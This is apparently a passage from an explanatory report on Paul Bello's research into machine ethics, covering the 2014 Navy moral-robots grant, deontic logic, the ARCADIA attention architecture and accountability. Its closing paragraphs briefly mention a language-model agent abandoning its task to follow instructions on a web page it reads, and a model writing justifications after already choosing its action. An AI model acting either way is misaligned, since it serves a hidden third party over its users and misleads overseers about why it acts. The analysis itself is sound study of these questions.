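In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research announced the largest project connected with Bello. Tucker reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, published by the news site Defense One, that the agency would pay university researchers $7.5 million over five years to explore how to build a sense of right and wrong into autonomous robots. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project. He defined moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on.

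Tucker named Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown as the universities taking part in the grant. RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) opens by listing only Rensselaer, Tufts, Brown and the Navy, but the end of the release lists John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale as consultants, which explains the difference. Malle led the work at Brown. The Rensselaer members were Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Mei Si, an expert on computer models of emotion.

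The project combined Bello's two approaches. Psychologists would find out how people represent norms, assign blame and talk about both, while logicians would formalize the reasoning. Scheutz's HRI Lab at Tufts planned to put the results into DIARC, its existing software architecture for robots, and finally to demonstrate robots acting ethically under changing conditions and conflicting goals.

Bringsjord contributed a hierarchy of reasoning systems. The lowest and fastest level only flags situations that raise an ethical question, using methods inspired by IBM's Watson. The next level combines deduction with analogy, and the higher ones use slower and more expressive logics. Other software would translate English into formulas and the robot's proofs back into English. In RPI's example, a robot medic carrying urgent medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thighbone.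 If it stops, it may find that the Marine could bleed to death unless it applies traction, which will cause him intense pain. Bringsjord wanted the robot to reason through such cases on board, because he thought no finite set of rules written beforehand could cover every situation in war.

Another example from Rensselaer's RAIR Lab, where Bringsjord's group works, involves a robot that must help all injured soldiers and finds two of them but has only one health pack. It should not freeze and help neither. This is harder for standard deontic logic than it looks. Let a be "the robot treats the first soldier" and b "the robot treats the second":

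1. Ought(a)
2. Ought(b)
3. a → ¬b

If the robot takes line 3 as proved, it can infer Ought(a → ¬b). Together with line 1, that gives Ought(¬b), which contradicts line 2. The contradiction comes from a shortage of supplies even though everyone has behaved well, whereas Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon required someone to neglect a duty. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could then prove that it may abandon both men. The logicians therefore needed a system that can rank or suspend duties, which was part of the purpose of the higher levels.

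Si and Bringsjord's group also worked on emotion. They were preparing to show two robots at a conference in Chicago that May, one that gives in to the temptation to take revenge and one whose moral logic makes it resist.

### How people judge robots

Psychologists on the project soon asked whether people make different moral judgments about robots and humans, a question the 2013 argument had not addressed. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported what they believed was the first such comparison. In two online experiments, 316 participants in total read about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person for the good of many, and who either did so or did not. They judged whether the choice was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the human or robot deserved.

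Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but they blamed a human who did so more than one who did nothing.

A robot built to follow the norms people apply to one another would therefore tend to do nothing in such a case, and people would blame it more than a human who made the same choice. So machine ethicists who accept Bello and Bringsjord's advice need data on how people judge machines as well as each other. The experiments cannot show whether the sacrifice is right, and people may judge a real robot differently from an imagined one in an online questionnaire.

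This paper won an award at the conference where it appeared. The Tufts HRI Lab lists it among the grant's publications, but that does not prove the grant paid for the experiments, because the list also includes papers from 2011 and 2012, before the grant existed.

### Bello on military robots

Bello spoke publicly about military robots mainly in October 2013, at the European conference, and in May 2014, when journalists asked about the grant. Both times he tried to move the discussion away from weapons. He told Tucker that robots "may still be forced to make moral decisions" even when they carry no arms. After a disaster, for instance, a robot might have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. In WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, he said that the rules of engagement and humanitarian law are explicit but leave gray areas, where people rely on "moral common sense".

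His grantees gave further examples. In an interview with Stacey (2014) for *Right from Wrong*, Malle asked whether a robot should follow a child's or an older adult's faint cry from earthquake rubble, and what a medical robot should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and no doctor can be reached. Scheutz and Malle described a self-driving car that must hit a pedestrian, endanger its driver or swerve into oncoming traffic, and so could kill someone whatever it does, even though it has no weapons.

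These examples show that unarmed machines will face situations where moral considerations matter, but the machines may not need to do the moral reasoning themselves. A hospital could give its robot a fixed rule about morphine and keep a doctor always on call. Malle thinks there is no alternative to moral robots once machines have duties of care, and that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". His argument is strongest for situations that nobody foresaw, when there is also no one to ask.

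Bello went further in his 2013 slides, writing that people must stop discussing whether to build machines that can handle moral situations, since this was already happening, and start discussing how to build them with the least harm. He described his own job as "making autonomy less dumb", especially where robots work closely with people. But the fact that engineers are building something does not show that they should. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) returned to the question of whether to build such machines. They criticized the claim that robots must have moral reasoning because they will inevitably play a larger part in our lives, and examined other common reasons, including preventing harm, winning public trust and understanding human morality better.

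Bello told the 2013 conference that the Pentagon had no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions to use lethal force. He cited Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. But in May 2014 he told Tucker that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

The directive allowed senior officials to approve lethal fully autonomous weapons, so Tucker's statement that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots" overstates it. Tucker's article also quotes the scholar Heather Roff complaining that the decision to field such a weapon need not reach the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, again requiring senior review rather than banning these weapons.

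### Would a moral robot care?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot. He argued that morality requires moral agency, and that for this "we need to understand others and know what it means to suffer". He said engineers could install rules, but the robot "won't really care" and would only be following its designer's idea of ethics. Sharkey thought that helping wounded soldiers was a good use for such a system, but feared that the military would extend it to weapons that choose whom to kill without human control.

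Tucker also presented two views more favorable than Sharkey's, though neither was a reply to him. Wendell Wallach, who chaired a technology and ethics group at Yale, distinguished full moral agency from two lesser kinds of morality. In operational morality, the designers foresee every situation and program the right response. A robot needs functional morality when it meets situations they did not foresee and must do some ethical reasoning itself. Wallach added that robots might choose better than people because they can consider more courses of action. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech had written in 2007 that robots would never be perfectly ethical on the battlefield but could behave more ethically than human soldiers, partly because they follow the rules of engagement to the letter.

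Both could be right without Sharkey being wrong, because they were talking about how a robot behaves and he was talking about what it is. A robot that feels nothing might still kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. Sharkey's objection has practical consequences only if caring about people affects what an agent does. It may do so where no rule applies, by making someone notice that the situation matters.

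For those cases, Arkin said in a 2013 lecture quoted by WORLD that a robot should not shoot if it cannot identify something. That is a sensible default for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. But it doesn't work for the rescue robots Bello preferred to talk about, because people stay trapped under rubble if the robot does nothing when in doubt.

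## Attention and moral agency at the Naval Research Laboratory

By 2015 Bello had moved from managing grants at the Office of Naval Research to doing research at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, and the Office was funding his work. In 2017 he directed the laboratory's Interactive Systems Section. He still gave the laboratory as his affiliation in 2024, but no source gives a title for him after 2017.

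His main collaborator there is Will Bridewell, a computer scientist who also has a degree in psychology and was previously a research scientist at Stanford. Together they designed ARCADIA, a cognitive architecture built around attention, and directed the research program based on it.

### How ARCADIA works

In *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture*, Bridewell and Bello (2015) criticized the best-known architectures for lacking a unified account of attention. Their own architecture, ARCADIA (Adaptive, Reflective Cognition in an Attention-Driven Integrated Architecture), has a single focus of attention and labels its contents by world, as Polyscheme does.

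Separate modules called components do all the computing, and the rest of the system cannot inspect how they work. They put their results in a shared space called accessible content. The system runs in cycles, each of which represents 25 milliseconds of human perception:

1. The components receive the accessible content from the previous cycle and the current focus of attention, which is a single item from that content. Some also receive images from a camera or video.
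2. Each component that finds something it can work on does so and reports its results. These become the new accessible content.
3. An attentional strategy, which is a priority list, picks one item from the new content as the next focus.

The focus can change what most of the components do, so the choice of focus largely controls the system.

This design draws heavily on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which the mind makes conscious information available to many unconscious processes at once. Bridewell and Bello assumed that accessible content corresponds to what a person is conscious of, though they were prepared to revise this. Their later argument about moral agency depends on a similar assumption.

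Bridewell and Bello first demonstrated ARCADIA on change blindness, people's tendency to miss a change in a picture when something briefly interrupts their view. Two balls appear, and the program has time to attend to only one before a blank screen hides both. While they are hidden, the other ball turns from red to green. The program never stored that ball as red, so it reports no change and records a new green ball. After a second interruption the ball is red again, and this time the program reports the change. Bridewell and Bello did not compare the program's timing with people's.

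In 2016 they listed six features that together are enough to give a system a rich capacity for attention:

- It is limited and selective.
- It can turn inward, to a memory for example, or outward to the world.
- Something can capture it, or the agent can direct it on purpose.
- It favors some mental processing over the rest.
- It helps to integrate the results of different mental processes.
- It helps to make information conscious.

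### A test against human data

In *Goal-Directed Deployment of Attention in a Computational Model*, Lovett, Bridewell and Bello tested ARCADIA on multiple-object tracking. They used an experiment by Luu and Howe in which 15 people watched eight identical disks. Two or four disks turned red to mark them as targets. Then all eight turned black and moved around for 5.5 seconds, sometimes passing through one another. Finally, two disks lit up in turn, and the participant had to say correctly whether each was a target.

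In half the trials the disks moved in straight lines and turned only at the edge of the display. In the other half they also changed direction at random every 300 to 600 milliseconds. Predictable movement helped people track two targets but not four.

The model follows all its targets at once by looking for each near its last position. This fails when disks overlap, so the model also directs attention to whichever target has another disk closest to it. It uses the attended target's recent path to work out where that target should reappear, and can do this for only one target at a time.

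| Targets | Correct, predictable movement | Correct, unpredictable movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.8% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 72.4% |

As with people, the difference was statistically significant for two targets but not for four. Lovett and colleagues explained that with four targets, two are more often at risk of being lost at the same time, and the model loses the one it is not attending to. These losses occur no matter how the disks move, so predictable paths help less.

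The evidence for the model is the pattern across the four conditions, which is a good result for a model with three adjustable parameters. The overall accuracy is not evidence, because the team chose the disks' speeds to bring it close to 75%, as Luu and Howe had done for their participants. The 15 simulated participants were runs of one program on different videos, so with more videos the 2.9-point difference for four targets might have become significant too. The experiment tests only how a goal directs visual attention, not whether attention makes anything conscious.

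Other ARCADIA models extend the work to related abilities. *Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System*, by Bridewell and Bello, covers people's failure to notice obvious things while they concentrate on something else. *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA*, by O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello (2018), describes a model of working memory.

### The thermostat, the deer and the person

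*There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017) connects this research with Bello's older interest in moral machines. Bello and Bridewell began with the textbook definition of a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it expects to maximize its performance measure. They objected that it does not account for responsibility.

Their main example is Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' house, stabbed his mother-in-law to death and then drove to a police station, apparently while asleep. A jury acquitted him because his actions were unconscious and involuntary, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict. Parks could drive a car and find a knife, so he was an intelligent agent by the usual definitions in AI, which cannot distinguish him from a murderer who was awake. Bello and Bridewell concluded that if Parks was not accountable, neither is a machine with nothing like the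 distinction between conscious and unconscious information.

They then distinguished three levels of control:

| Example | How it acts | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Responds in fixed ways to a fixed set of conditions | Needs none |
| Deer | Can also imagine what might happen and respond to that | Has it, but does not control it |
| Person | Can also weigh actions against norms and stick to a choice | Controls it |

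Bello and Bridewell compared AI systems to a thermostat, which cannot consider whether to follow its rule, and to a thirsty deer that smells a bear and can weigh drinking against fleeing. They placed Soar at the deer's level because it can simulate alternatives, but they placed "essentially all" AI systems that act in the world at the thermostat's level.

A norm describes what an agent ought to do, and an agent that can think about a norm can also break it. Bello and Bridewell imagined a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He might take it without thinking, remember that stealing is wrong and walk away, or decide to steal it anyway. He might also reason that taking it is stealing only because he lacks permission, that buying it would give him permission, and that the shopkeeper might let him pay later.

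Bello and Bridewell wanted an agent that can "choose to do otherwise" when someone gives it a task, whereas the robots of 2006 were to do only what they could prove permissible. They described what such an agent needs but did not discuss whether a navy should want one.

They argued that both norms and commitment require attention. To apply "do not steal", the man must ask whether the rule covers this sandwich, whether anyone has given him permission, even implicitly, and what will happen if he takes it. He can't answer these questions without keeping his mind on them. Commitment requires attention because temptations capture a person's attention. Someone on a diet who walks into a café that sells donuts may buy one because she is hungry and sees nothing else to eat. If she knows how her own attention works, she can avoid the café, or go in with the explicit goal of not buying a donut.

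### Does responsibility require awareness?

The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Bello had already cited in 2015, supports the premise about consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* explains, Levy and others argue that consciousness spreads information widely through the mind, so a conscious person can respond to many kinds of reasons. On this account, a sleepwalker's behavior comes from low-level processes that most of those reasons never reach, and it usually does not reflect his values.

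The encyclopedia also describes a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas that counts against the premise. Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the liquor store. He never decides to break his promise and does not know that he is forgetting it, yet he seems to owe an apology. On one explanation, he is responsible because the processes that direct his attention, though he is unaware of them, normally respond to his reasons. On another, those processes misrepresented what mattered to him, so he acted in ignorance and may have an excuse.

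The first explanation would keep attention central to Bello and Bridewell's theory but remove the need for conscious access to each act. They could reply that Randy made the promise consciously and could have set himself a reminder. But their premise is more plausible in a weaker form, which requires only that a responsible agent be *able* to bring its actions and norms to mind. Unlike Parks, Randy had that ability as he drove past the store.

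Bello and Bridewell admitted that nobody understands awareness well enough to build it. They hoped that its "informational component" would be enough for accountability, meaning that a machine would need some information to be available for reasoning and veto, and some not to be. If Levy is right about why consciousness matters, this hope is reasonable, since a program can make information widely available whether or not it feels anything. But making information widely available is not enough on its own, because ARCADIA already does so and nobody would blame the program for missing a ball that changed color. The encyclopedia lists other things simple artificial agents lack, including long-term projects, a sense of right and wrong, and control over their own aims.

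Bello later gave a reason to doubt that information is enough. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) noted that conscience is partly a motivational force, which makes people think longer about decisions others may judge them for. They wrote that handing such decisions to a machine without subjective experience "seems like cheating". They also saw no settled way for society to punish a program. A machine could therefore have all the control that the 2017 article describes and still not be accountable in the usual ways.

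The claim that control requires attention is also open to question. Bello and Bridewell showed how attention could support the use of norms and commitment, but this does not prove that nothing else could. People need to be selective partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, while a machine, according to the encyclopedia, might keep thousands. But even a very large memory would not let a robot check every consequence of every action, as the case of Briggs's soda cans showed. A robot probably needs some way of selecting what matters, though not necessarily a single focus like ARCADIA's.

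### Knowing which actions are one's own

Bello and Bridewell listed several questions they had not answered. One was how a student who raises her hand in a crowded class knows that the arm is hers and that she raised it. Others were when an agent represents itself as acting, how a possible action becomes conscious, and how considering that action turns into an intention.

Two years earlier, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord had used logic to work on the first two questions. They set aside whether free will is compatible with determinism and started from evidence that ordinary people tend to call a choice free when it is intentional, unconstrained and in line with the person's desires. They argued that a moral robot needs a concept of itself, because acting intentionally requires awareness of what one is doing.

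They illustrated this with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess. He stopped only when he realized the torn bag was in his own cart. "The shopper with the torn bag is making a mess" and "I am making a mess" were about the same man, but only the second thought led him to do something about it. The logic Bello and colleagues used, the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, has a special symbol for such beliefs about oneself.

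In their simulated example, a robot has a duty to help injured comrades, but a hacker has infected it with a virus. Whenever it intends to help someone, the virus makes it attack him instead. They worked through three cases:

1. The robot has no knowledge of which actions are its own. The virus takes over, and the robot attacks. From its own behavior it infers that it intended to harm the man as well as to help him, which is a contradiction.
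2. The robot knows that an action is its own if it formed the intention, sees itself acting on it and knows of no other cause. The virus takes over, but the robot finds no intention behind the attack and shuts itself down.
3. The robot has the same knowledge and there is no virus. It recognizes the help as its own action and treats the man.

The example shows why a robot might need the word "I", but Bello and colleagues made the problem easy by assuming that every agent perceives everything that happens. The virus also leaves the robot's self-monitoring and off switch alone, which a competent hacker would not do. They called their results "relatively minor" compared with what a full theory of free choice would need. The robot could not yet reason about whether an agent could have acted differently, or give reasons different weights.

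Each paper supplies some of what the other lacks. The logic gives the robot a way to tell its own actions from other events, which the 2017 article does not. But the robot in the logic perceives everything and has no need to select what to attend to, so the logic does not explain how an agent with limited capacity would notice what its own arm is doing.

### Later work and language-model agents

Bello also surveyed the wider field with Malle, who had worked on the 2014 grant. In *Computational Approaches to Morality*, Bello and Malle (2023) described morality as a way for communities to regulate behavior through norms and sanctions for breaking them. They traced computer models of morality to moral science, the study of how people behave, and philosophical ethics, the study of how they should behave.

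According to the publisher's summary, Bello and Malle's *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) found that most of the research deals with moral decisions, often through rules written in formal logic and more recently through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Bello and Malle found fewer models of moral judgment, partly because judging someone requires reasoning about causes, alternatives and other minds, and fewer still of moral emotions, sanctions and communication.

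He has kept working with both of his main collaborators. Academic Tree's *Paul Bello, Ph.D* page lists him as a coauthor of Bringsjord's 2024 paper on compromised perception. Bello and Bridewell's *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency* (2025) returned to the subject of their 2017 article in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*.

*The Technology of Outrage*, which examines bias in systems that screen job applicants or assess criminal defendants, is the closest of these works to a comment on current AI. Bridewell and colleagues wrote that the AI systems in use "are not moral agents". They argued that to be biased in the way a person can be, a system must represent alternatives explicitly, reason about which of them fit its norms, let that reasoning guide its choice, and carry out the choice intentionally. They proposed reserving the word "prejudice" for this kind of bias.

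They also suggested a two-stage design. The first stage ranks the options by patterns in its training data, and the second checks them against explicit norms of fairness and can veto them. Bridewell and colleagues compared this to a person rebelling against learned habits. People could read and debate the norms, which is an advantage over bias hidden in training data. But the second stage would catch only the kinds of unfairness its norms describe.

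Neither this paper nor the 2017 article discusses agents built on language models, which can read a written policy, propose several actions and cite the policy as a reason to reject one. Their placement on the 2017 scale is therefore this report's inference. They rank above the thermostat because they can describe and compare hypothetical outcomes, as Soar does. They also meet part of the standard for a person, since their norms can be explicit and they can refuse an instruction.

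Whether these models meet the other requirements depends on what causes their actions. If a model settles on an action first and writes the justification afterward, the norm has not guided its choice. An agent fails the separate test of commitment if it drops its task to follow a different instruction on a web page it is reading. By attention, Bello and Bridewell meant an ability that an agent can direct on purpose to keep its norms and goals in mind. The mechanism that engineers call "attention" in these models gives different weights to many pieces of text at once, so its presence does not settle whether they have that ability.
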